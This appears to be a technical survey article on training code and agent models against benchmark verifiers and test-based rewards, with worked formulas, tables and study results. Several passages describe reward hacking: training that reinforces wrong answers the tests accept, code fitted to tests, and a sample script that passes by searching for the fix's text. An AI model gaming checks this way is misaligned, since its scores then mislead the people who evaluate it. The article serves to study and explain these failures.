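# Using evaluation benchmarks as training or feedback signals for code and agent models

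## From scoring outputs to training on the score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. For models that write code, the rule is usually a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests and records a pass or a fail. Because this scoring needs few resources and no human grader, developers also use it to train models, guide them in the middle of a task, and choose between versions of a model. These uses can make a model better at programming, but a developer who has pushed a model towards a high score can no longer treat that score as a neutral measurement.

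The verifier is the program or judge, such as a test suite, that decides whether an output passes. A rollout is one attempt at a task by the model, from the prompt to the final result. The reward is the number that a training method tries to increase by changing the model. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts and a control loop. An agent is a model that works through a harness in many steps, reading the result of each action before it takes the next.

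### What the tasks look like

In 2021 the standard code task was a single function. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model receives the first line of a function and a short description, and has to write the rest. Problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common. In outline, the task and some of its tests look like this:

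```python
def common(l1: list, l2: list):
    """Return the sorted, unique elements found in both lists."""

assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], []) == []
assert common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]
assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4]) == [2, 3, 4]
```

Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that countless different programs do the same job, and found that wrong programs often scored higher on similarity than right ones. Tests check behaviour instead, but only on the inputs someone chose to include. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) showed a wrong answer to HumanEval's Problem 58 that passes the benchmark's tests. It sorts the common elements of two lists and then converts them to a set, a Python type that does not preserve order. The numbers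 in the original tests happen to come out in the right order, but they do not when both lists are 6, 8, 1. When Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests about 80-fold, scores dropped by as much as 19 to 29 percent, depending on how many attempts the score allowed, and two open models that had ranked no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it.

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved when the model gets k attempts at each and one success is enough. Codex, the model Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt (pass@1) and 70.2% with 100 (pass@100).

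Drawing exactly k attempts per task and looking for a pass gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Chen and colleagues therefore drew a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c attempts that passed, and calculated for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n contain no success. Averaging pass@k over all tasks gives the benchmark score. If a model makes five attempts at a task and two pass, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 0.7. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.4. The simpler estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k would give 0.64 for two attempts. It is too low on average, while the formula above is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions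 it averages out to the true value. The count c includes every attempt that passes the tests, even incorrect ones.

Writing single functions is a small part of what programmers do. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from whole repositories. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. Each task includes the text of the issue, a fixed snapshot (commit) of the code from before the human fix, and two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail until someone makes the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests cover existing behaviour and must keep passing; a typical task has about 51 of these.

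One such task, django-11099, comes from the web framework Django. The issue reports that the username validator allows a newline at the end of a name. In the snapshot, the pattern for valid names ends in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final newline, so the validator accepts "alice" followed by a newline. The human fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. A fail-to-pass test for this issue would submit a name with a trailing newline and expect a rejection, and a pass-to-pass test would check that plain "alice" remains valid. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives only the issue and the code, not the tests. The verifier then applies the model's patch and runs both groups of tests, and the task counts as resolved only if they all pass. Claude 2, the best model in the original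 experiments, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for OpenAI, had reached 80.9% by February 2026.

Terminal-Bench is more general again, since the answer need not be a code change at all. The agent works at a command line inside a container, an isolated copy of an operating system, and the tests inspect the state in which the agent leaves it. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, describe the 89 tasks of version 2.0, each of which is a directory:

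```
task_directory/
    instruction.md    the goal, in ordinary language
    task.toml         settings
    environment/      a recipe for building the container
    solution/         a reference solution
    tests/            test.sh, which checks the result
```

In an invented example, the instruction might ask the agent to find the ten addresses that sent the most requests in a web server's log and list them in a named file, most frequent first. The agent opens the log, tries some commands, writes the file and stops. The test script then compares the file with the correct list. Real tasks can be far longer. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) keeps the same format, but its tasks take hundreds of steps and include repairing a robot's mapping software and reproducing a scientific figure. The instruction is the agent's only specification.

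Harbor, the framework that runs these tasks, requires the test script to write a number to a file called `reward.txt`. In the sample task in Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task*, the number is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the first version of Terminal-Bench, the benchmark's own code translated test output into a pass or a fail, which tied each task to that benchmark's software. Now every task produces its own reward, as Harbor's developers explain, so other software can use the same task directory for training without any edits. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* shows how to connect a set of such tasks to a training library. The trainer starts the container, lets the model work, runs the tests once at the end of the rollout and reads the number as the reward.

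### The same number as estimate and as target

Verifiers sometimes reject correct work and accept wrong work. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that reject correct work. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which 26 of the 500 Verified tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1, and fixed 19 tasks and removed eight for version 4.0.

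A modest error rate is acceptable when a benchmark is used only to score fixed models, because a measurement that is off by a few points is still useful if the error is about the same for each model. Errors matter more in training, which searches for the model that scores highest and so keeps any change that raises the score, whether or not it improves the model's work.

In an invented example, a model truly solves 60 of 100 tasks. The tests accept all 60 right answers and 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so the model scores 64, which is four points too high. Suppose the model is then trained with the test results as its reward. It makes many rollouts on each task, and training makes the behaviour behind the accepted ones more likely. On a task the model cannot solve, the only rollouts that earn a reward are wrong answers that pass the tests, so training reinforces only those. If this continues until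 30 of the 40 wrong answers pass, the model scores 90 but still solves only 60 tasks.

| | Tasks truly solved | Wrong answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 4 of 40 | 64 |
| After training that reinforced accepted wrong answers | 60 | 30 of 40 | 90 |
| After training that taught the tasks | 89 | 1 of 11 | 90 |

The last row is the result the developer wanted, but the score does not distinguish it from the row above. The tests stayed the same, but the mix of wrong answers shifted from ordinary mistakes, which the tests mostly catch, to the particular mistakes they miss. An error rate measured on one model's answers is therefore a poor guide to the error rate after training against the same tests.

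A formula makes the routes to a higher score explicit. If s is the share of tasks truly solved, g the share of right answers that the tests reject and f the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

score = s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f

Training can raise s, which is the intended effect. It can also raise f, as in the example; researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. Or it can lower g by teaching the model the unstated requirements of the tests. A model that has learned to name its function `get_annotation` gains a point without having become a better programmer. In practice, training mixes these three effects, in proportions that depend on how easily the model finds each kind of accepted answer. If the model can find right answers and the tests are hard to fool, most of the gain may well be real.

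### Five degrees of reuse

Between reporting a score and training on the exam itself lie several intermediate practices. In order of how strongly the verdicts shape the result, they are:

1. Scoring only. Developers run a finished model on the benchmark and report the number. No decision about the model depends on it. The error in the score is whatever the tests get wrong about that model's ordinary answers.

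2. Choosing between versions. Developers score several candidates and keep the best. In the Terminal-Bench experiment of *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), research agents iterated on 36 of the 89 tasks, starting from the benchmark's own harness, while the other 53 formed a held-out set, meaning tasks that play no part in development and serve only for the final measurement. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar loop on a harness that writes verifiers. They tried 32 rounds of edits, judged each by agreement with official verdicts on a validation set, and kept four. The verdicts teach the model nothing here, but the winner will tend to be a version that was somewhat lucky on those tasks.

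3. Feedback while the model works. The verifier's output reaches the model, or a program that selects among its answers, before the answer is final. The model's weights stay as they are. Chen and colleagues measured what this access is worth on a version of Codex that solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt. Out of 100 attempts per problem, submitting the one to which the model gave the highest average probability raised the figure to 44.5%. Submitting one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%.

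4. Reward on similar tasks. The model trains on tasks that resemble the benchmark, with the same kind of verifier, and the benchmark's own items stay out. Pan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Task*, had an agent write some 15,000 new tasks in the Terminal-Bench format. A large model attempted them, the tests accepted 5,004 of its 14,040 rollouts, and after a further filter 3,221 remained as examples for smaller models to imitate. One of these, Qwen3-32B, went from 4.1% to 31.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In this case the verdict served as a filter on the examples; in reinforcement learning it enters the training directly, as a number to maximise.

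5. Training on the test items. The model trains on the very tasks that later produce its score, or on their published solutions. Nobody need intend it. SWE-bench draws on public repositories, which many developers also use as training data, and OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash, given nothing but the identifier of the Django task described above, could reproduce its fix word for word. Such contamination makes a score partly a measure of exposure, and OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified for that reason.

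The category depends on which tasks the reported score covers, as well as on how the model was trained. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 880 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench for reward and kept 175 newer ones for testing. The score on those 175 counts as reward on similar tasks. A single score for all 1,055 would have come mostly from training on the test items. When Jimenez and colleagues trained their own model in 2023, they likewise took its training examples from 37 repositories that supplied no test tasks.

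### Goodhart's law

The principle behind this ordering comes from economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law the wording most people now quote: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

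A benchmark score is the sum of true quality and an error, so searching for a high score selects for both. A search that compares a handful of candidates can pick up only the errors those candidates happen to have, while a longer search, or one that can shape its candidates, finds larger errors. Zhang and colleagues make this point about self-improving systems, where a loop that selects by a flawed verifier's verdicts ends up optimising for the flaw.

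The amount of search grows quickly along the list. A developer who chooses between ten versions uses ten scores. When a model gets feedback while it works, the search runs separately on every task. Suppose that a model cannot solve a certain problem, but each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a wrong answer that the tests accept. If a program allows 100 attempts and submits whatever passes, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. In training, each verdict also changes the model that makes later attempts. Li and colleagues ran 768 updates with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of more than 786,000 verdicts in a single training run.

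Unlike the other uses of a benchmark, training on its test items lets a model score perfectly by recalling the answers, even if the verifier never makes a mistake. A model trained on similar tasks may learn to exploit a flaw in their tests, but this raises its benchmark score only where the benchmark's tests share that flaw.

Goodhart's law doesn't predict how quickly a measure degrades under pressure, though, and the list is ordered by the amount of pressure, not the damage done. A careful verifier used as a reward on fresh tasks may harm a measurement less than a sloppy one used to choose between fifty versions. The terminal results show how hard it is to judge the damage from the score alone. Pan and colleagues found no close matches between their synthetic tasks and the Terminal-Bench tasks, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for a rise from 4.1% to 31.8%. The gain in such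 work also doesn't come only from the verifier's verdicts. When Pi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on synthetic terminal tasks, it reached 12.4% with all the rollouts, failures included, and 5.1% with only those that passed the tests, though the unfiltered set was also three times as large. Much of what these models learned was probably how to work in a terminal at all, but a higher score on Terminal-Bench doesn't separate that from learning the benchmark's particular format, including its containers and style of instruction.

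## Test results as rewards in code generation

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model directly on the verifier's scores, is simplest on self-contained programming problems because each rollout is a single program that a test suite can check in seconds.

### One training step

Many recent systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each program against others that the same model wrote for the same problem. One training step goes like this:

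1. The current model writes several programs for each problem in a batch. The programs for one problem form a group.
2. A sandbox runs every program on the problem's tests. Li and colleagues stopped a program after three times the reference solution's running time, with a minimum limit of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30.
3. A reward function turns each program's test results into a number.
4. The trainer compares that number with the group's average. The result is the program's advantage.
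5. The trainer changes the weights so that programs with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If program i has reward r_i, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

In practice, trainers add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. The update follows the sum of A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x), where π(y_i | x) is the probability that the model gives to program y_i for problem x, and ∇ log π(y_i | x) is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The whole program shares one advantage, so the update does not distinguish a faulty line from the correct lines around it.

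Suppose the model writes four programs, which pass 100%, 75%, 0% and 0% of the tests. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, so only the first program gets a reward. A pass-rate reward is the share of tests passed, so the first program still gets 1 and the second gets 0.75.

| Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
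| 100% | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 75% | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.98 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.98 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the first program gets 0.75/0.433. With the pass-rate reward, the mean is 0.4375 and the standard deviation is 0.446. The choice of reward matters most for the second program. The all-or-nothing reward penalizes it as much as the two programs that pass no tests, making it less likely, while the pass-rate reward makes it more likely even though it is wrong.

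Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. With the all-or-nothing reward, each passing program gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p), where p is the share of the group that passes. In a group of 16, that is 3.87 if one program passes and 0.26 if 15 pass. A wrong program gets the same boost if it is the only one that passes the tests.

Earlier methods used fixed reward values. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave −1.0 to a program that did not compile, −0.6 to one that crashed, −0.3 to one that failed a test and +1.0 to one that passed them all. It also trained a second model, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and used it to score individual tokens. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) generated new programs throughout training and, for many types of error, penalized only the faulty line. It also added partial credit,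 with a reward that rose from −0.3 to 1.0 with the share of tests passed.

### When a group teaches nothing

If every program in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the test results contribute nothing to the update. Suppose each program passes with probability q, independently of the others. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the chance that a group of G programs is silent in this way is

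q^G + (1 − q)^G

The first term covers groups in which every program passes, and the second covers groups in which none does. For q = 0.1 and G = 8, the result is 43%.

| Chance that one program passes | Silent groups, 8 programs | Silent groups, 16 programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |

A model's average pass rate can hide how many groups of rollouts provide no training signal. If a model almost always solves half of its training problems and almost never solves the rest, its average pass rate is 50%, but in nearly every group all the rollouts receive the same reward, so there is nothing to learn from comparing them. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on competition problems, with ten rollouts per problem and up to four attempts in each rollout. Under an all-or-nothing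 reward, 60 to 70% of the groups provided no training signal.

When all rollouts for a problem earn the same reward and so give no training signal, trainers can generate more rollouts or choose problems that the model sometimes solves. Some discard these groups and keep sampling until the batch is full, which takes more computing time. Partial credit seems to require less computation because the tests have already run, and their individual results can distinguish programs that an all-or-nothing reward treats alike.

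### Partial credit

Li and colleagues tested whether a pass-rate reward leads to a better model. They trained on the 880 LiveCodeBench problems and 2,641 from LeetCodeDataset, another collection of programming problems, and tested on 403 held-out problems from the two sources. They compared the rewards on three models under GRPO. They repeated the comparison on one of the models under RLOO, which compares each reward with the mean of the others in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. They kept everything else fixed.

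| Model and method | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The pass-rate reward brought no reliable gain with one attempt and was slightly worse with 16. The difference at pass@16 has the same sign in all four rows, but two points is only about eight problems, so the evidence that partial credit does harm is weaker than the evidence that it fails to help. In the first setting, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training and then lost its lead. The two resulting models solved nearly the same training problems, with matching results on 97% of 3,521. Giving harder tests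 more weight did not help (40.4% at pass@1), nor did using the pass rate for the first third of training and the all-or-nothing reward afterwards (40.6%).

The pass-rate reward did distinguish between more programs. Among groups that gave any signal, 47.2% of the programs had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. To test the effect of the resulting updates, Li and colleagues took an early checkpoint and 392 problems on which no program in the group passed every test. For each problem, they applied one small update and measured whether it made a known correct solution more probable. The probability barely changed. When they added a correct program to the group, it rose noticeably.

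They then looked at updates from one program at a time. Within the same group, some programs pushed the model towards the correct solution and others pushed it away, so the effects largely cancelled. One of their examples asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. One program divides very large integers and passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time, but its method can't lead to a full solution. Another is closer to a proper solution but passes fewer tests because of a logical error. A pass-rate reward reinforces the first program and penalises the second, even though the second needs only a small repair.

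Such reversals were common. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 sort the wrong programs into near misses and dead ends, with dead ends including wrong algorithms and code fitted to the tests. Both kinds appeared in the group for 318 of the 392 problems, and in 116 of those 318 (36.5%) the best-scoring dead end passed more tests than the best-scoring near miss. In 57% of all 392 problems, at least one dead end had a positive advantage while at least one near miss had a negative one. This last figure depended heavily on the judge, falling to between 22 and 27% when GPT-5.4 sorted the programs. The share of reversals was steadier, at 29 to 37% across both judges and four versions of the instructions.

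Wang and colleagues identify another fault in the pass rate, which is that easy tests outnumber hard ones. On 53% of the problems in TACO, a set of competition problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B before training, meaning that over 80% of its programs passed each one. If a problem had 18 easy tests and two hard ones, a program that passed only the easy tests would score 90%, and so would a program that passed both hard tests but failed two easy ones. Both would earn the same reward, although the second passed the tests that the model still needs to learn to pass.

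Their method, VeRPO, changes the weights of the tests. If a share ρ of the group's programs passes a test, the test's weight is

exp(−αρ) / N(ρ)

where N(ρ) is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate and α sets how strongly the reward favours hard tests. Division by N(ρ) stops the 18 easy tests from outvoting the two hard ones by sheer number. VeRPO combines this partial credit with a separate reward for passing everything.

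On problems from the competition site Codeforces, with up to four attempts per problem, training with the all-or-nothing reward gave a pass@1 of 31.6%, compared with 29.4% for the raw pass rate and 40.4% for VeRPO. Partial credit accounts for only part of VeRPO's gain, since a version without partial credit but with VeRPO's other changes, such as a bonus for succeeding in fewer attempts, reached 34.7%. With a single attempt per problem, the setting closest to that of Li and colleagues, VeRPO's average gain over the all-or-nothing reward was only 1.3 points.

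In both studies, the raw pass rate was a poor reward. Li and colleagues' difficulty weighting did not correct for the number of easy tests, which may explain why it failed while VeRPO succeeded. However, VeRPO's results come from its own developers, and its benefit in single-attempt training is small enough that an all-or-nothing reward remains a reasonable default.

The case for partial credit is stronger at the start of training on problems that the model almost never solves, because an all-or-nothing reward then has few full successes to reinforce. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports faster and steadier learning on a set of synthetic tasks when Qwen3-4B-Instruct first trained for 100 steps on per-test rewards and then switched to all-or-nothing. Li and colleagues found no such benefit from their two-stage schedule, but their training problems were easier for their main model, which solved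 77% of them at least once with the all-or-nothing reward.

### Tests written by models

All of these rewards need tests, but most programming questions on the web have none. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models write them. They started with 124,000 Python questions from existing training sets. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each as a self-contained problem and proposed about 20 tests, each with an input and an expected output. Many of the expected outputs were wrong, so they had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, solve each problem, then deleted every test that its solution failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five tests left, which left about 89,000 questions with an average of 16 tests each.

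This filter measures agreement between two models. It discards good tests when the stronger model solves a problem incorrectly, which is most likely to happen on hard problems, and it keeps bad tests when both models misread a question in the same way. Zeng and colleagues still found that filtering improved a reward model, a neural network that learns to rate programs without running them. They had the reward model pick the best of 16 programs. When its training data was built using filtered tests, the average score of its picks rose from 45.2% to 47.7% for programs by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 56.6% to 57.6% for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct.

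For reinforcement learning, Zeng and colleagues kept the quarter of the questions with low and varied pass rates and used an all-or-nothing reward. After 80 steps, the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, rose from 53.0% to 78.0% on HumanEval+, which expands HumanEval's tests. Its LiveCodeBench score barely changed, from 28.7% to 28.5%. The instruction-tuned version, which had scored 86.0% on HumanEval+ before this training, gained an average of 0.7 points across all benchmarks. Much of the base model's gain on HumanEval+ therefore probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. When the learned reward model replaced the tests, the base model averaged 49.1% instead of 52.3%, and Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking.

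The same model can also write both the programs and the tests. *Code-A1* (2026) describes systems in which the two skills improve together through self-play, and others in which a model writes generators for deliberately difficult inputs, such as ones that make slow programs time out. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that self-written tests are noisy and tend to match the wrong code that the model wrote alongside them. Using a reference solution from another source, or having a person check a sample of the expected outputs, makes the reward less dependent on the model being trained.

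### Rewards that do not run the code

Running tests takes time, and several cheaper signals are available. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards on 1,438 hard problems from the dataset that Zeng and colleagues had built:

- Format: 1 if a script can extract code from the answer.
- Syntax: 1 if the code parses as valid Python.
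- Static checking: the score out of ten from Pylint, a program that looks for undefined names, unused variables, poor style and similar faults without running the code, divided by ten.
- Similarity: resemblance to a reference solution, with a weight of 0.3 on the wording and 0.7 on the structure.
- Execution: the share of tests passed.

Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained with GRPO for up to 719 steps. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder write code from left to right. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from a masked sequence and fill it in over many passes. The table gives pass@1 in percent for the models before GRPO training and after training with each of the two most successful rewards.

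| Model | HumanEval: untrained | Static checking | Execution | LiveCodeBench: untrained | Static checking | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4 | 85.4 | 91.5 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8 | 85.4 | 84.8 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 33.6 |
| DiffuCoder | 65.2 | 67.7 | 59.1 | 13.4 | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1 | 73.8 | 68.3 | 17.4 | 18.9 | 19.9 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to running tests. Static checking worked better overall for three of the four models, and running the tests roughly doubled the training time of the two left-to-right models. Format and similarity rewards often failed to improve a model, and the similarity reward cut DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score from 13.4% to 7.1%.

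The differences are too small to support firm conclusions, at least for the left-to-right models. On HumanEval, Seed-Coder's gain from static checking is one problem out of 164, and Qwen2.5-Coder's gain from execution is five. Zeng and colleagues had measured the same untrained Qwen2.5-Coder model at 91.5%, so a different evaluation set-up can shift the score as much as the best reward did here. The execution reward was the fraction of tests passed, so the study compares static checking with partial credit but not with an all-or-nothing reward.

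Static checking with Pylint does not test whether a program solves the problem, so a tidy program that computes the wrong thing can get full marks. Where static checking helped, it probably taught the models to avoid careless faults in solutions they could already nearly write. Further training on it alone would probably improve tidiness more than correctness.

Combining rewards did not reliably solve this. Qwen2.5-Coder reached 90.9% on HumanEval with the sum of all five rewards, just below its score with the execution reward alone. DiffuCoder fell from 65.2% before training to 47.6% with the format and execution rewards combined. It did better when the rewards came one after another, from format to syntax to static checking to execution, with each stage starting only after the model did well on the one before. The best such schedule left it at 64.6% on HumanEval and 13.8% on LiveCodeBench,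 about where it began.

### Several attempts with feedback

In multi-turn training, the model submits a program, sees a test result and tries again, so a rollout contains more than one program. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) divided each problem's tests into a visible set of the four easiest and a larger hidden set. After every attempt, the model saw one visible test that its program had failed. The reward came mainly from the hidden tests, with adjustments for improvement over earlier programs and for the format of the answer.

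The COBALT method avoids generating whole conversations during training. A reference model first produces conversations of up to three attempts, and a script cuts them off at various points. The model in training then writes only the next program, and GRPO compares several candidates for that one step. This approach relies on the fact that, in self-contained problems, a bad attempt does little lasting damage because the next one can replace the entire program.

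After eight rounds of revision on LiveCodeBench, COBALT raised Qwen3-8B from 32.3% to 38.5% and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 22.7% to 31.7%. Chen and colleagues also set their results for Qwen3-8B beside those that Wang and colleagues had published for multi-turn training with GRPO and with VeRPO:

| Training method | First attempt | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|
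| GRPO | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| VeRPO | 29.1 | 33.1 |
| COBALT | 26.8 | 34.9 |

The rows are only loosely comparable because Wang and colleagues describe a LiveCodeBench set that goes back to May 2023, while COBALT's covers only January to April 2025, and the limits on answer length also differed. In the COBALT row, the model gains eight points by revising its first attempt, which scored fairly low.

A model's first attempts can be weak because of how it was rewarded in training. *MusaCoder* (2026), on training models to write low-level programs for graphics processors, warns that rewarding the last or best attempt encourages weak first attempts and heavy reliance on feedback. Its reward therefore gives the most weight to the first attempt. *ExecCritic* (2026), on training models to repair software, uses fixed reward values for the same purpose. A patch that passes both the test used for feedback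 and the full official suite earns 1.5 if it is the first attempt and 1.0 if it came after revision. A patch that fails the feedback test earns 0.1.

Training on feedback also makes a model rely on it more. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests, so that no correct program could pass either. Over eight rounds, their fine-tuned COBALT version of Qwen3-8B fell from 47.0% to 41.4% on the unaltered hidden tests because it rewrote working programs to satisfy the altered ones. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fell. When Chen and colleagues added conversations with wrong tests to the training data, the same Qwen model rose from 47.7% to 50.5% under the same conditions. The reward in that training still came from correct tests, so the model learned to treat a failed visible test as evidence about its program that could be wrong.

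### Longer tasks

Li and colleagues studied short competition programs and did not address agent tasks. Their result may not apply to those tasks, because the length of a task affects both how much partial credit is needed and how good it is.

Feedback beyond a final pass or fail matters more on tasks with many stages, because full successes are rarer. If a task has ten stages and an agent has a 70% chance of getting through each, it completes the whole task 2.8% of the time, and about 80% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and so provide no training signal. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) raises this problem for repository tasks and adds that a final pass or fail does not distinguish a short, orderly rollout from a long, wasteful one.

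Partial scores may be more informative on long tasks than on competition problems. The tests of a competition problem mostly feed different inputs to one algorithm, so a program can pass many of them with an approach that will never work. The subtasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* are steps toward the final result. An agent that has finished eight of ten is usually closer to the goal than one that has finished two, if the early steps are necessary and the agent's approach doesn't block the later ones.

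Agents can also be trained without step-by-step credit. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome-only rewards can suffice for long interactive tasks if the training procedure addresses the other causes of stalled training. *FC-SWE* (2026) gives each complete attempt its own verifier reward but also trains the agent to recover from a failed patch, comparing first attempts and recoveries on the same issue.

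On repository tasks, rewarding an agent for the share of tests it passes can be worse than giving no partial credit. On a SWE-bench task with the typical 51 pass-to-pass tests and a single fail-to-pass test, an agent that changes nothing passes 51 of 52 tests and gets a reward of 0.98. An agent that fixes the issue but breaks two existing tests gets 0.96. A reward for such tasks has to require that the existing tests still pass, and give credit only for progress on the requested change.

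## Agent benchmarks as training environments

To practise on a repository task, an agent needs the issue, the tests and, for each rollout, a fresh copy of the project that runs with the right library versions. A training environment consists of a task, a sandbox to work in and a verifier. SWE-bench's test tasks have all three, but its separate training set of 19,008 examples has only the issues and the human fixes, so a model can imitate those fixes but can't test its own.

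In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing parts, partly by hand. They collected 64,689 tasks from 358 Python repositories, picked 11 repositories with many tasks each, and set up the software from the projects' configuration files and documentation. About 200 hours of human work produced SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 tasks on which the human fix passes more tests than the original code. At that rate, building several hundred thousand tasks would be impractical.

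### One pull request, step by step

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, gave this work to an agent. Most of them belong to the Qwen team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In an invented example, a library's `parse_size` function rejects "1.5 GB" because it expects whole numbers. A user reports the problem, and a developer opens a pull request that changes `sizes.py` and adds a test. The pipeline turns the pull request into a training task as follows:

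1. Selection. Filters reduce 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 to about a million. They drop very large changes and changes without tests, favour those with a linked issue, and remove any that overlap with known benchmarks.
2. Splitting. A language model divides the change into a fix patch (the new code in `sizes.py`) and a test patch (the new test).
3. Restoring the old code. The repository goes back to its state before the fix, and the pipeline adds only the test patch. The bug is still there, along with a test that exposes it.
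4. Building. An agent installs the dependencies in a sandbox and writes a script, `evaluation.sh`, that exits with code 0 for a pass and any other code for a fail. The script can run the developer's tests or, if no simple command starts them, a new test that the agent writes.
5. Confirming. The script must fail on the buggy code and pass once the fix patch is in place. If it doesn't, the agent sees the result and tries again. It has two tools for switching the fix on and off, so it can also check its own work along the way.
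6. Storing. The pipeline saves the result as a container image. In reinforcement learning, another agent starts from the issue and the buggy code, and its reward is 1 if the script passes on its patch and 0 otherwise.

The chance to repair a failed script raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set of pull requests. Still, a script can meet the condition in step 5 without testing anything. Here are two candidates for the invented example:

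```bash
# accepted: runs the code
pytest tests/test_sizes.py -k decimal

# rejected: searches for the text of the fix
grep -q "float(number)" sizes.py
```

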